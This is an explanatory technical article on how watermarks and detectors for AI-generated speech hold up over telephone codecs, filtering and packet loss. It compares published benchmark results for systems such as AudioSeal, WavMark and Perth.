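# How well AI speech provenance signals survive telephone and compressed channels

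## What happens to speech, and to signs of its origin, during a phone call?

Synthetic speech is speech that a computer generates from written text or by turning one person's voice into another's. Clinics and companies use it to place and answer telephone calls, and fraudsters use it too. *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2020 case in which criminals imitated a company director's voice and persuaded a branch manager to transfer $35 million. Gaubitch (2024) says in *The Complexities of Watermarking Audio Speech Signals* that telling real speech from fake is now far beyond a human listener. Gaubitch directs research at Pindrop, which sells detection software and so has an interest in that view, but the view explains why engineers look for signs of origin that a machine can check.

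A provenance signal is anything that lets a listener or a machine learn where speech came from. Telephone calls have three main kinds, which support quite different conclusions.

A watermark is an inaudible pattern that the maker of a speech generator deliberately adds to its output. Gaubitch describes the typical form as a pseudo-random sequence of +1s and −1s mixed into the speech, which a matching detector can search for. A match is evidence that that particular generator made the speech. Finding no match establishes very little, because many generators add no watermark and a bad line may have destroyed one that was there.

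A synthetic-speech detector requires no changes to the generator. It is a classifier, a program trained on many examples of human and synthetic speech to recognise which features tend to occur in each, and it looks for traces left by the generating process. It outputs a score, and a high score means that the speech sounds synthetic. The score is a statistical judgement about the sound and usually doesn't identify the tool or person responsible.

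The remaining kind of signal travels beside the audio. A telephone company can attach a digital signature to the calling number when it sets up a call, and a publisher can attach a signed record to a sound file. A valid signature identifies the party that sent the call or file. Because it does not depend on the sound, line noise does not affect it, but it also does not show whether a voice is synthetic. A bank with a properly signed number can call with a human or synthetic voice, and the signature does not distinguish between them unless the bank adds a statement about the voice.

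### From the generator to the codec

A clinic's automated caller might tell a patient, "Your appointment has moved to Thursday." The speech generator produces this sentence as a series of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. A typical generator might produce 24,000 samples a second, so a two-second sentence is 48,000 numbers. Sampled audio can represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so this sentence can contain frequencies up to 12,000 Hz.

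A telephone call carries a much narrower range of frequencies. Narrowband telephone speech has 8,000 samples a second and keeps frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Wideband speech, which operators market as "HD voice", has 16,000 samples a second and reaches about 7,000 Hz. Before lowering the sampling rate, the equipment filters out the frequencies that the new rate cannot hold. This filtering can remove signs of the speech's origin before compression begins. For example, if part of a watermark or a trace of synthesis is at 5,000 Hz, a narrowband call removes it, while a wideband call lets it through to the next stage.

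The clinic's computer feeds its samples straight into the call, so the sentence is injected speech. If someone instead holds a phone up to a laptop's loudspeaker, the result is played speech. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all reshape that sound before the phone processes it.

The device then processes the sound. Valin and Bran (2016), in *WebRTC Audio Codec and Processing Requirements*, describe what this should include for WebRTC, the technology behind calls made in a web browser. Software that does not control the whole recording path should automatically adjust the volume to within 6 decibels of a target level, or about half to double the target amplitude. Devices should also have echo cancellation, which removes the other party's voice when the microphone picks it up from the loudspeaker. Part of that process weakens whole regions of the spectrum and can spoil music, so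 Valin and Bran want users to be able to turn it off for music. Many phones and calling apps also use noise suppression, which is designed to remove faint patterns that resemble noise.

A subtler disturbance affects timing. Valin and Bran point out that a computer's recording and playback hardware often run on different clocks, so their sampling rates differ slightly. If the difference is 50 parts per million, then at 16,000 samples a second the two drift apart by 48 samples a minute, or about three milliseconds. No listener would notice, but a watermark detector that relies on finding its pattern at exact positions has to search for the shift.

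### Copying the wave, or modelling the voice

The sentence now reaches the codec, which compresses speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. Speech codecs work in one of two broad ways, and the difference explains much of what happens to hidden signals.

G.711, a standard from 1972, copies the waveform by rounding each sample separately to one of 256 values, which are closely spaced for quiet sounds and further apart for loud ones. At 8 bits per sample and 8,000 samples a second, it uses 64 kbit/s. The rebuilt wave follows the original closely, with a little rounding error that acts like added hiss. A faint pattern inside the telephone band therefore has a fair chance of surviving if the hiss does not mask it.

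AMR and AMR-WB, the main codecs of mobile telephony for two decades, instead describe speech using a simplified model of the vocal tract. In a human speaker, the vocal cords produce a buzz or rushing air produces a hiss, and the throat and mouth shape it into vowels and consonants. The encoder cuts speech into 20-millisecond frames and finds, for each frame, a filter to represent the shape of the mouth, a pitch, and a few pulses from a fixed list to represent the buzz or hiss. It tries many combinations, rebuilds the sound from each, and keeps the one closest to the original, giving less weight to errors that louder speech nearby will mask from the ear. The encoder sends only the codes for that combination, and the decoder runs the model with them to produce speech.

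*RTP Payload Format for AMR-WB* (Lakaniemi, Ojala and colleagues, 2001) lists nine modes from 6.6 to 23.85 kbit/s, each working on frames of 320 samples. At 12.65 kbit/s, a common setting, a frame is 253 bits, or less than one bit per sample, compared with eight in G.711.

Compression can weaken a watermark because the codec saves bits in the same places where the watermark's designer hides the pattern, those where listeners won't notice a change. It causes a different problem for synthetic-speech detectors, because the decoder at the receiving end is itself a small speech synthesizer and human callers' voices also pass through it. Compression can therefore blur the traces of the original generator while adding machine-made regularities to genuine speech.

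EVS, the newer codec for 4G and 5G calls, and Opus, the standard codec for calls in a browser, combine the two approaches. They can use a voice model at low bitrates and switch to coding the strength of individual frequency components, as music codecs do, when that suits the sound or the available capacity. *Enhanced Voice Services (EVS)*, from Fraunhofer IIS, a research institute that helped develop the codec, lists minimum rates of 5.9 kbit/s for narrowband and wideband speech and 9.6 kbit/s for superwideband sound (up to about 14,000 Hz). The rates for EVS and Opus below match those that Shi and colleagues list, and the range for AMR comes from the software company Fora Soft.

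| Codec | Samples per second | Frequencies carried | Bitrate (kbit/s) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 | 8,000 | about 300–3,400 Hz | 64 | copies the waveform |
| AMR | 8,000 | about 300–3,400 Hz | 4.75–12.2 | voice model |
| AMR-WB | 16,000 | about 50–7,000 Hz | 6.6–23.85 | voice model |
| EVS | 8,000–48,000 | up to 20,000 Hz | 5.9–128 | voice model and frequency coding |
| Opus | 8,000–48,000 | up to 20,000 Hz | 6–510 | voice model and frequency coding |

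Because bit rates range so widely, a test result that names only the codec can be misleading. "Survives Opus" could refer to a test at 6 kbit/s or at 510 kbit/s, which are very different conditions. A neural codec takes the modelling approach further by rebuilding speech with a neural network from a short series of codes.

### Across the network

On an internet-based network, the encoded frames travel in packets, often one frame in each. The clinic's two-second sentence becomes 100 packets. They arrive at uneven intervals, so the receiver holds them briefly in a buffer and may stretch or shorten the speech a little to keep the conversation flowing. Packets that never arrive, or arrive too late to use, leave gaps.

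Packet loss concealment fills those gaps with speech guessed from what came before or after. In a simple version, the decoder reuses the last good frame's filter and pitch for the missing 20 milliseconds. If the next frame is missing too, it continues at a lower volume, and after several missing frames it fades to silence or background noise. Codecs that model the voice predict each frame partly from earlier ones, so the sound may take a few frames to recover once packets start arriving again. Shi and colleagues chose loss rates of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% to cover conditions from ideal to severely degraded. At 5%, about five of the clinic's 100 packets go missing, and the patient hears a tenth of a second of speech the decoder made up. This speech contains no new part of a watermark, only a distorted repeat of an earlier part, and it is synthetic even when a person is talking.

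Many calls cross between networks that use different codecs, so a gateway has to transcode the speech, decoding it from one codec and encoding it again in another. According to *Additional WebRTC Audio Codecs for Interoperability* (Proust, 2016), the gateway unpacks the stream, smooths out the arrival times, repairs losses, decodes, re-encodes and sends new packets. For most conversions that involve AMR-WB at 12.65 kbit/s, transcoding lowers listeners' ratings by about 0.2 to 0.3 points on the five-point scale that telephone engineers use. Packet losses on both sides of the gateway are worse, because one concealment method then works on the output of another. Two systems that share no better codec fall back on G.711, and the call loses its wideband sound.

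A later wideband link cannot restore that sound. Suppose the clinic's phone system sends the sentence to the telephone company in G.711, and the mobile operator re-encodes it in AMR-WB for the last stretch. The patient's phone may show an "HD" symbol, but the call contains nothing above about 3,400 Hz, and the sentence has now been through both kinds of codec. This is realistic for AI callers in particular. Shankaran, founder of the voice-AI company CallSphere, describes set-ups in which a bridge converts high-quality EVS audio to a form of G.711 on its way to the AI model. If the model's replies leave over the same connection, they start out in narrowband.

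At the end of the path, the patient's phone decodes the last set of frames and turns the numbers back into a voltage that drives the earpiece. A detector could run on the phone, in the operator's network or on a call centre's recording, and in each place it would receive a differently damaged copy of the sentence.

Signed information, by contrast, travels in the messages that set up the call or in a file's header, so codecs do not degrade it. But it is lost entirely if a network along the way does not forward it.

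### Which codecs carry calls in 2026

In an ordinary telephone call, the codecs depend on the two parties' networks. In a call between two copies of the same app, the app's maker controls both ends, the codec is often Opus, and the audio usually needs no transcoding, although the connection may still drop packets. Browser calls fall in between. Valin and Bran require browsers to support both Opus and G.711. Browsers should offer Opus first, but they use G.711 to connect to older phone systems.

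Uploaded recordings are a different matter. A voice clip on a social network did not have to arrive within a fraction of a second, so the software could resend lost packets and use a high bitrate. A detector can also examine the whole file, as many times as it likes. Many published tests of watermarks and detectors use clips of this sort, and their results carry over to telephone calls only if the clips have first gone through something like the path above. (A recording of a phone call, of course, has the phone call's damage already in it.)

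Regulators count lines and minutes rather than codecs, so any ranking of how common each codec is would be an inference. Mobile networks clearly dominate conventional calling. The UK regulator Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026) counts 164 billion minutes of fixed and mobile calls in 2025, 91% of them from mobile phones. Of the country's 21.4 million fixed voice lines, 12.9 million were mainly managed internet telephony. The US regulator FCC's *Voice Telephone Services* (2026) counts connections instead of minutes, and lists 395 million mobile subscriptions, 63 million internet telephone lines and 15 million traditional switched lines in June 2025.

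How a mobile call carries speech depends on whether it runs over 4G or 5G, or falls back to an older network. Ericsson (2026), the network equipment maker, counts 3.1 billion 5G subscriptions and just under 4.6 billion 4G subscriptions early in the year. Those figures overstate the reach of 4G and 5G calling, because a phone can use 4G for data and still place its calls over 2G or 3G. *Ensuring emergency calls always get through*, from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports that almost 400 of the world's 730 mobile operators had a live 4G calling service in January 2026. The major US operators have closed their 2G and 3G networks. In Ukraine, which is earlier in the transition, calls over 4G and Wi-Fi made up a little over 40% of Kyivstar's voice traffic in December 2025, and 61% in the city of Lviv, according to hi-tech.ua's *In Kyivstar’s network, 40% of voice traffic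 comes from VoLTE and VoWiFi*.

Even on 4G, the codec varies by operator. Two of the three main Philippine operators use EVS and the third uses AMR-WB, according to AAP's *Ookla Study in Manila*, a press release about a comparison of their call quality. Most internet links between company phone systems and the telephone network use G.711 by default, according to Esrot's *VoIP Codec Comparison 2026* (2026), which is weaker evidence because it is a vendor's guide.

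Many calls are made inside apps, and Ofcom's 164 billion minutes do not include them. Kizhakedath, in *Ofcom launches review on regulation of wholesale call markets*, reports research that found 81% of small and medium-sized businesses used WhatsApp for voice or video calls. Ofcom gave such changes in habits as background to its new rules for wholesale calls, according to ISPReview's *Ofcom Sets Out Changes to UK Wholesale Landline and Mobile Call Markets* (2026).

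The evidence suggests that AMR-WB and EVS carry most mobile calls in countries where 4G calling is well established, and that AMR remains common elsewhere. G.711 probably handles most business lines and many of the connections between networks, while internet calls probably use Opus or an app's own codec. For fraud calls to a bank or automated reminders from a clinic, the main concern is a mobile codec at one end and G.711 at the other. Testing a watermark or detector only on Opus at a high bitrate doesn't show whether it works under that combination.

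### Counting hits and false alarms

The following example illustrates most of the measures used in tests of provenance signals. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, of which 100 use a synthetic voice and 9,900 a human one. A detector scores each call, and the bank flags every call that scores above a chosen threshold. It flags 90 of the 100 synthetic calls, a detection rate of 90%, and 495 of the 9,900 human calls, a false alarm rate of 5%.

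Those numbers mean that the fraud team has 585 flagged calls to deal with, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are synthetic. The detector is working properly, but there are so many human callers that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the synthetic callers it catches. This problem tends not to show up in test sets. Shi and colleagues, for example, built theirs from equal numbers of real and fake clips, which is a sensible way to compare detectors but does not reflect the mix of calls that a bank receives.

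A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. A program that flags every call has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. Lowering the threshold always catches at least as many synthetic calls, but it also causes more false alarms, so two detectors can be compared only when both rates are known for each.

Researchers often combine the two rates into a single number, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same. If the bank lowers its threshold until it flags 93 synthetic calls and 693 human ones, it misses 7% of the synthetic calls and wrongly flags 7% of the human ones, so the equal error rate is 7%. The measure is useful for ranking detectors, with lower being better, but few organisations would use that threshold in practice. A bank might tolerate false alarms on only one call in a thousand, and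 two detectors with the same equal error rate can perform very differently at that level.

For watermarks that carry a message, such as a number identifying the generator, another measure is bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits that the detector reads correctly. If the detector reads 14 of 16 bits correctly, bit accuracy is 87.5%. Guessing gets half the bits right on average, so a bit accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

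Middling scores are therefore easy to overrate. Suppose the bank knows which 16 bits to expect and declares a watermark present whenever at least 12 match, a bit accuracy of 75%. If unmarked speech yields random bits, it will pass that test by chance about 3.8% of the time, or about 380 false alarms in 10,000 unmarked calls. Requiring 14 matches cuts the rate to about 0.2%. Reading an unknown message is harder than confirming an expected one. If each bit is right 87.5% of the time and errors are independent, all 16 are right in only about 12% of attempts, unless the message includes spare bits for correcting errors.

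## How is a watermark put into speech and found again?

Spread-spectrum watermarking changes speech very slightly at many frequencies, following a secret pattern that a detector later checks for. Each change is too weak to detect alone, so the detector combines thousands of them. *AWARE* (Pavlović, Stanarević and colleagues, 2025) credits Cox and colleagues with bringing the method to watermarking in the 1990s, when the main purpose was copyright protection.

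Looney and Gaubitch, in *Robust spread spectrum speech watermarking using linear prediction and deep spectral shaping*, adapt it to synthetic speech that reaches call centres. Their encoder and detector share a pseudo-random sequence of 63 values, each +1 or −1. The encoder cuts the speech into 20-millisecond frames and measures the level, in decibels, of 63 bands between 500 and 3,650 Hz, each 50 Hz wide. It raises a band by a small amount δ where the sequence has +1, and lowers it by δ where the sequence has −1. If s is a band's original level and w is its value in the sequence, the new level is

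x = s + δw

With δ at 1 decibel, each band's amplitude changes by roughly 12%. The encoder then turns the altered levels back into sound.

The detector has the received speech and the sequence, but not the original speech. It multiplies each band's level by the matching +1 or −1 and averages the results over all N values it has collected:

C = (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N) / N

The sequence is unrelated to the speech, so the speech's own variations get plus and minus signs at random and mostly cancel. The watermark doesn't cancel, because +1 times +1 and −1 times −1 are both 1, so every band contributes δ. The average C is therefore near zero for unmarked speech and near δ for marked speech. The detector reports a watermark if C is above a threshold, such as half of δ.

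### Why longer speech helps

The cancellation is never exact. If the speech levels have a standard deviation of σ and the N values are independent, C varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of σ/√N, so using four times as much speech halves the variation.

Suppose δ is 1 decibel and σ is 10 decibels, so the watermark is ten times weaker than the variation it hides in. With 100 values, the scatter of their average is as large as the watermark, and a halfway threshold produces 31% misses and 31% false alarms. Both rates fall to 16% with 400 values, 2.3% with 1,600 and 0.13% with 3,600. At 63 values per frame, collecting 1,600 values takes about half a second.

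Looney and Gaubitch measured an equal error rate of 27.7% on single frames of speech that they had reduced to 8,000 samples a second. If frames were independent, averaging over ten of them would cut that rate to about 3%, and averaging over thirty would cut it to below 0.1%. Neighbouring frames of real speech resemble each other, so the true gain is smaller. A small neural network did better than the plain average, with an error rate 98% lower over thirty frames. Only frames containing speech count, so a caller who says "yes" and then waits gives the detector very few frames to use.

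Longer clips also help only up to a point. In *SilentCipher*, Singh, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) tested several watermarks after noise, filtering, compression and other changes. For audiowmark, an open-source tool that uses traditional signal processing, average decoding accuracy rose from 26% with 6-second clips to 79% with 12-second clips, and remained at 79% with 24-second clips. Averaging over repetitions reduces random errors, but it can't recover a pattern that a distortion has wiped out in every repetition.

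### What a narrower line costs

Suppose a watermark has equal strength at every frequency from 0 to 8,000 Hz, the full range of speech sampled 16,000 times a second. A narrowband telephone line keeps only 300 to 3,400 Hz, about 39% of that range. Each second of speech gives the detector 39% as many useful values, so it needs about 2.6 times as much speech to collect the same number. If it needs two seconds of the original speech to find the watermark, it would need a little over five seconds of speech from the telephone line.

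This calculation assumes that the noise, including the speech itself, is equally strong relative to the watermark at every frequency, that the values are independent, and that the pattern continues throughout the speech. It also assumes that the codec does no further damage and that the detector ignores the missing frequencies. If the detector still averages in equally noisy values from those frequencies, the watermark's contribution shrinks to 39% while the scatter stays the same, and detection takes about 6.7 times as much speech.

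A designer who expects telephone calls can avoid most of this loss. Looney and Gaubitch put only 5 of their 63 bands above 3,400 Hz, and Pavlović and colleagues confine their watermark to 1,000 to 4,000 Hz.

### How AudioSeal learns its own pattern

In newer watermarks, neural networks learn what to add to the speech and how to detect it. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a pair of networks trained together. The generator takes a piece of speech and produces a faint sound of the same length, which the system adds to the speech. The detector then scores every sample, at 16,000 samples a second, from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain the watermark.

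During training, the system damages the marked speech before the detector receives it. It replaces some stretches with silence, other recordings or the unmarked original, so that the detector learns where a watermark starts and stops. It also applies filters, noise, echo, speed changes or compression, more often choosing the distortions that cause the most errors. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes and to keep the added sound quiet relative to the surrounding speech.

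Training traces each error back through every step to see which adjustment would reduce it. MP3 compression involves rounding, which blocks that calculation, so San Roman and colleagues apply the real compression on the way forward and treat it as if it had changed nothing when tracing errors back. SilentCipher uses the same method. When Singh and colleagues removed the simulated compression from training, decoding accuracy on MP3 files fell from 100% to zero.

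A learned watermark may therefore fail on distortions that its designers left out of its training. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 22 audio watermarks, lists MP3, AAC and the neural codec EnCodec among AudioSeal's training distortions, but no telephone codec and no packet loss.

AudioSeal decides whether a clip has a watermark by averaging the scores over the whole clip and comparing the result with a threshold, 0.5 by default. This can miss the watermark in a recording that contains both sides of a call. If the synthetic voice speaks for 40% of the time and the detector scores every sample perfectly, the average is 0.4 and the call passes as unmarked. A call centre would need to analyse the caller's side separately or use the scores of individual samples.

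AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels. The detector has 16 additional outputs, one per bit. It averages each output over the samples it classifies as watermarked, then selects the closest known label. In San Roman and colleagues' tests with 10,000 possible labels, AudioSeal both detected the watermark and selected the right label for 56% of clips, averaged over a range of edits.

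### Where other designs put the watermark

Most alternatives to AudioSeal alter a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency is at each moment, and then turn it back into sound.

| Watermark | What it alters | Where the watermark sits | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | the waveform | where speech is strongest, mostly lower frequencies | 16 bits, plus a separate presence score |
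| WavMark | the spectrogram | mostly higher frequencies, repeated every second | 32 bits, some used for locating it |
| Timbre | spectrogram strengths | across frequencies, repeated in every time frame | 10 bits |
| SilentCipher | spectrogram strengths, only downwards | lower half of the frequency range | 32 or 40 bits |
| Perth | spectrogram strengths | low frequencies | 1 or 16 bits |

WavMark (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses one reversible network both to hide the message and to read it. The start of each one-second block is unknown, so the detector tries a new starting point every twentieth of a second and checks whether the first few bits match a fixed pattern. According to San Roman and colleagues, the pattern has 10 bits. Random bits would match it once in 1,024 tries on average, so an unmarked ten-second clip, with about 180 starting points, would have roughly a 16% chance of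 at least one accidental match if the tries were independent. A reliable detector would therefore require evidence beyond a single match. The search is also slow. Unmarked clips of up to ten seconds took 1.7 seconds on average to check, compared with about 3 milliseconds for AudioSeal.

Timbre is instead designed to detect voice cloning. In *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) mark recordings of a real person so that a speech generator trained on them reproduces the watermark along with the voice. They simulate the steps of voice cloning when training the watermarking model and average the message over time. They recovered at least 99% of the bits from the cloned speech they tested.

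SilentCipher only weakens parts of the spectrogram, and never by more than their existing strength, so most of the watermark has to go into the loudest parts. Perth, from the voice-generation company Resemble AI, adds its changes to low frequencies that louder sounds mask. In *PerTh Multimodal* (Meade, 2026), the company acknowledges that pitch shifts, low-pass filters, added noise and the removal of narrow bands all weakened the first version. Resemble AI rebuilt the system to withstand these changes, including the low-pass filtering that every narrowband call applies.

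A watermark's position in the frequency spectrum only partly predicts how well it will survive a telephone line. San Roman and colleagues found that AudioSeal did better than WavMark when a filter removed everything above 1,500 Hz, and worse when it removed everything below. But when Pavlović and colleagues removed everything above 4,000 Hz, close to the limit of a narrowband call, WavMark's message had no errors, while AudioSeal lost about 15% of its bits, though its detector still found the watermark in every clip.

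### The price of silence and of longer messages

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but also easier to hear. Looney and Gaubitch measured sound quality with PESQ, a computed estimate of listeners' ratings with a maximum of 4.5. At a strength of 4 decibels, their basic watermark scored 3.50. Weakening it at the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another raised the score to 4.07. At equal quality, the adjusted version also had fewer detection errors than the basic one in moderate noise.

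The amount of added sound is a poor predictor of whether people will notice it. AudioSeal's watermark is about 12 decibels stronger than WavMark's relative to the speech, yet San Roman and colleagues' listeners rated AudioSeal 77 out of 100 on average and WavMark 72, with 80 for untouched speech. The margins of error overlap. Singh and colleagues asked audio engineers to compare marked clips with the originals, and they heard a difference with WavMark but not with SilentCipher. Both teams were testing a competitor's system against their own, but both found WavMark more audible than Chen and colleagues suggest.

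A watermark is less robust when it carries a longer message. If a spread-spectrum watermark divides its values equally among 16 unknown bits, each bit gets one sixteenth of the evidence, so reading every bit as reliably as a single yes-or-no mark requires 16 times as much speech. Perth has a one-bit version that works on pieces as short as half a second, and a 16-bit version that needs up to two seconds for high accuracy and is much less robust to distortion. Meade reports that fewer than 80% of the 16-bit version's bits may be correct under some conditions.

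Meade also publishes detection rates for different thresholds. They match a calculation that assumes each bit independently has a 97% chance of being correct. The last column below repeats the calculation for 80%.

| Matching bits required, of 16 | False alarm rate | Detection rate, 97% of bits correct | Detection rate, 80% of bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | about 1% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 14 | about 0.2% | 98.9% | 35% |
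| 15 | about 0.03% | 91.8% | 14% |

The false alarm column is calculated on the assumption that unmarked speech produces random bits. San Roman and colleagues found that WavMark's detector instead tends to output zeros on real speech, so a message of mostly zeros would appear by accident more often than the formula predicts. The reliable way to measure a false alarm rate is to run the detector on a large amount of unmarked speech.

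### One threshold for every call

Researchers often choose a new threshold for each distortion they test, which makes a watermark look better than it would be in use. Suppose marked clips normally score about 0.95 and unmarked clips about 0.05. A bad line lowers the marked clips to 0.35 and raises the unmarked ones to 0.10. A researcher who knows which clips are marked can move the threshold to 0.2 and report perfect detection. A bank that left its threshold at 0.5 would miss every marked call. It couldn't safely use 0.2 for all calls either, because a different kind of noise might raise human callers' scores to 0.3.

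For each edit, San Roman and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best accuracy. This is a reasonable way to test whether any trace of the watermark remains. They report that after a filter removed everything below 1,500 Hz, AudioSeal's detection rate was 82%, but its false alarm rate was 60%.

Pavlović and colleagues, of the watermarking firm DeepMark, instead kept AudioSeal's threshold at 0.5 throughout. AudioSeal missed 68% of marked clips with added pink noise, a hiss that is stronger at low frequencies, whereas San Roman and colleagues had reported almost perfect detection under pink noise. It missed 93% after speed changes. The two teams used different clip lengths and strengths of distortion, so the threshold does not explain the whole gap. But in Pavlović and colleagues' tests, AudioSeal still read more than 90% of its message bits correctly under both distortions. Much of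 the watermark had evidently survived, although the detection score had fallen below the threshold.

The equal error rate has the same weakness because its threshold changes with each condition. This also applies to Looney and Gaubitch's results. A call centre might adjust its threshold for the codec on its own connection, but it usually can't tell how earlier parts of the route changed the sound. For telephone use, the most informative test sets the threshold once, on ordinary unmarked calls, and reports both error rates for every kind of line.

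### Marking speech afterwards or while making it

AudioSeal, WavMark and SilentCipher can mark any finished recording, so a company can add one of them to an existing speech generator. Speed matters if the generator is used for live conversation. San Roman and colleagues found that AudioSeal took an average of 7 milliseconds to mark a clip of up to ten seconds, while WavMark took 105. Because marking is a separate step, anyone running their own copy of the generator can leave it out.

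The alternative is to train the generator so that its speech already contains the watermark. Resemble AI's *Neural Speech Watermarker Update* describes training a speech model together with Perth, and some newer methods place the watermark in the codes of a neural codec. A built-in watermark is harder to leave out, but it has no special protection on a telephone line, because the line's filters and codecs act on the finished sound either way.

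### Which commercial voices have a watermark in 2026

Google has the broadest stated coverage. Google's *Gemini 2.5’s native audio capabilities* (2025) states that all audio from the Gemini 2.5 models, which can hold live spoken conversations, contains its SynthID watermark. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* announces the same watermark for a later text-to-speech model. These statements do not necessarily cover Google's newer pair of Gemini 3.8 speech models, which Scenario's *Gemini TTS* lists as current in October 2026.

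Resemble AI applies the Perth watermark by default to the voices it generates, although customers can configure it for each request, according to the company's *PerTh Watermarker*. ElevenLabs started later and is adding watermarks gradually, according to its *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. It began with all text-to-speech from free accounts and some paid features, with the remaining subscriptions and products due during July 2026. Nothing that ElevenLabs generated before June 2026 has a watermark. OpenAI's watermarking mainly covers images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), but the article does not establish that every OpenAI voice has a watermark.

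To check for all four companies' watermarks, a bank would need access to a detector for each. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human callers, and the detectors' mistakes were independent, the four together would wrongly flag about 4%.

Wider use of watermarks could also make synthetic-speech detectors less reliable. Resemble AI's *The watermark can't be optional anymore, so we made it the default* warns that a detector trained on marked synthetic speech and unmarked human speech may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the traces of synthesis. If a telephone line removed the watermark, that detector could miss the synthetic voice.

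## Do watermarks survive ordinary telephone codecs and lost packets?

Most watermarks survive general-purpose audio compression at moderate bitrates. Whether they survive a mobile call is far less certain, because researchers nearly always test with MP3, AAC or Opus, and hardly ever with the mobile call codecs AMR, AMR-WB and EVS.

O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) give the clearest side-by-side comparison in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*. They watermarked 200 five-second clips of studio-quality speech, then put these and 200 unmarked clips through the same processing. For each kind of processing, they set the threshold so that 1% of the unmarked clips caused a false alarm, then counted how many watermarked clips scored above it.

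They tested five watermarks. The previous section describes how AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre work. MaskMark multiplies the strengths in a spectrogram by a learned pattern. Collaborative watermarking trains the network that produces the speech generator's final waveform to leave traces that a detector can easily find.

After Opus compression at 24 kbit/s, the detection rate was 100% for Timbre, WavMark, AudioSeal and MaskMark, and 79% for Collaborative. After MP3 compression at the same bitrate, it was 100% for the same four and 64% for Collaborative.

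These are good results, but 24 kbit/s is a high bitrate for telephone calls, slightly above the highest AMR-WB mode and about twice the highest AMR mode. With only 200 clips, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%, and the 1% false alarm rate comes from two clips. Because the threshold changed with each kind of processing, a bank using one fixed threshold might get worse results.

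Filtering affected one of the five watermarks, Collaborative, more than compression did. When O'Reilly and colleagues removed everything above 4,000 Hz, roughly as a narrowband call does, Collaborative's detection rate fell to zero, while the other four stayed at 100%. Its detector evidently depended on higher frequencies, so a narrowband line would make the watermark undetectable even before a codec compressed the audio. All five survived a filter that removed everything below 500 Hz.

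Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, retested AudioSeal and WavMark on 1,000 clips of up to ten seconds, again at a 1% false alarm rate. Both were detected 100% of the time after Opus and MP3 at 32 and 64 kbit/s, and after the 4,000 Hz filter. After the open codec Vorbis at a low quality setting, WavMark's detection rate fell to 83%, while AudioSeal's stayed at 100%. The test made detection easier for WavMark by giving its detector the start of each one-second watermark block, which a bank receiving a call would have to search for.

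### Why an older benchmark found more failures

Results from 2024 were much worse. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre on 20,000 five-second clips from each of two speech collections, one covering 25 languages. It applied twelve ordinary kinds of processing, including Opus at 16 to 256 kbit/s and MP3 at 8 to 40 kbit/s. It reports that Opus caused very high miss rates while keeping good sound quality, and that MP3 could remove WavMark's watermark. Under Opus, watermarks were also less robust on women's voices than on men's.

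Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies set their thresholds. Liu, Guo and colleagues used unprocessed speech to choose theirs and kept them fixed, whereas O'Reilly and colleagues reset theirs for each kind of processing.

The 2024 test also made WavMark harder to detect. The detector first had to find WavMark's synchronisation bits, the fixed pattern that locates each block. The test set the threshold for the remaining message bits at zero, so detection depended entirely on matching that pattern. Juvela's 2026 version skipped the synchronisation check. A compressed clip with a few wrong synchronisation bits could therefore fail in 2024 and pass in 2026 with the same damage.

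A call centre would be closer to the 2024 setup, with a fixed threshold and no knowledge of where a block starts. Still, it is odd that Opus did so much harm across a range extending to 256 kbit/s when later tests found none at 24 or 32 kbit/s. Differences in software may explain part of this. AudioMarkBench is now best read as a warning about thresholds, not as a current estimate of how much Opus damages watermarks.

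All of these tests used the detector that matches the watermark. A single detector for any company's watermark, which a bank might prefer, works badly so far. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector on six watermarks and tested it on three others. On unprocessed speech, a marked clip scored higher than an unmarked one about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After background noise, slower playback or a neural codec, the average fell to about 54%. These results don't cover Opus, although the benchmark includes it.

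### Training a watermark through a real codec

Designers can prepare a watermark for compression by including compression in its training. Juvela and Wang (2024) did this with real MP3 and Opus encoders for their Collaborative watermark, described in *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis*. They traced errors back through the codec using the same shortcut as AudioSeal's designers. They trained separate versions at different bitrates, and the table gives equal error rates for three of them, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

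| Processing before detection | No codec in training | MP3 and Opus at 16 kbit/s in training | MP3 and Opus at 16–128 kbit/s in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Opus, 64 kbit/s | 0.5% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Opus, 32 kbit/s | 9.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Opus, 16 kbit/s | 41.6% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| MP3, 16 kbit/s | 48.4% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Vorbis, lowest quality tested | 27.1% | 5.8% | 12.1% |

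Without codec training, the watermark is nearly perfect at 64 kbit/s and almost useless at 16 kbit/s. A single test at 64 kbit/s would not have revealed this failure, which is a good reason to test attacks at many settings, as Wen and colleagues did in their 2025 survey. They reproduced nine watermarks and tested them on speech and music against 22 kinds of attack, with 109 settings in all. The attacks covered signal changes such as noise and compression, physical distortions, and processing with AI models.

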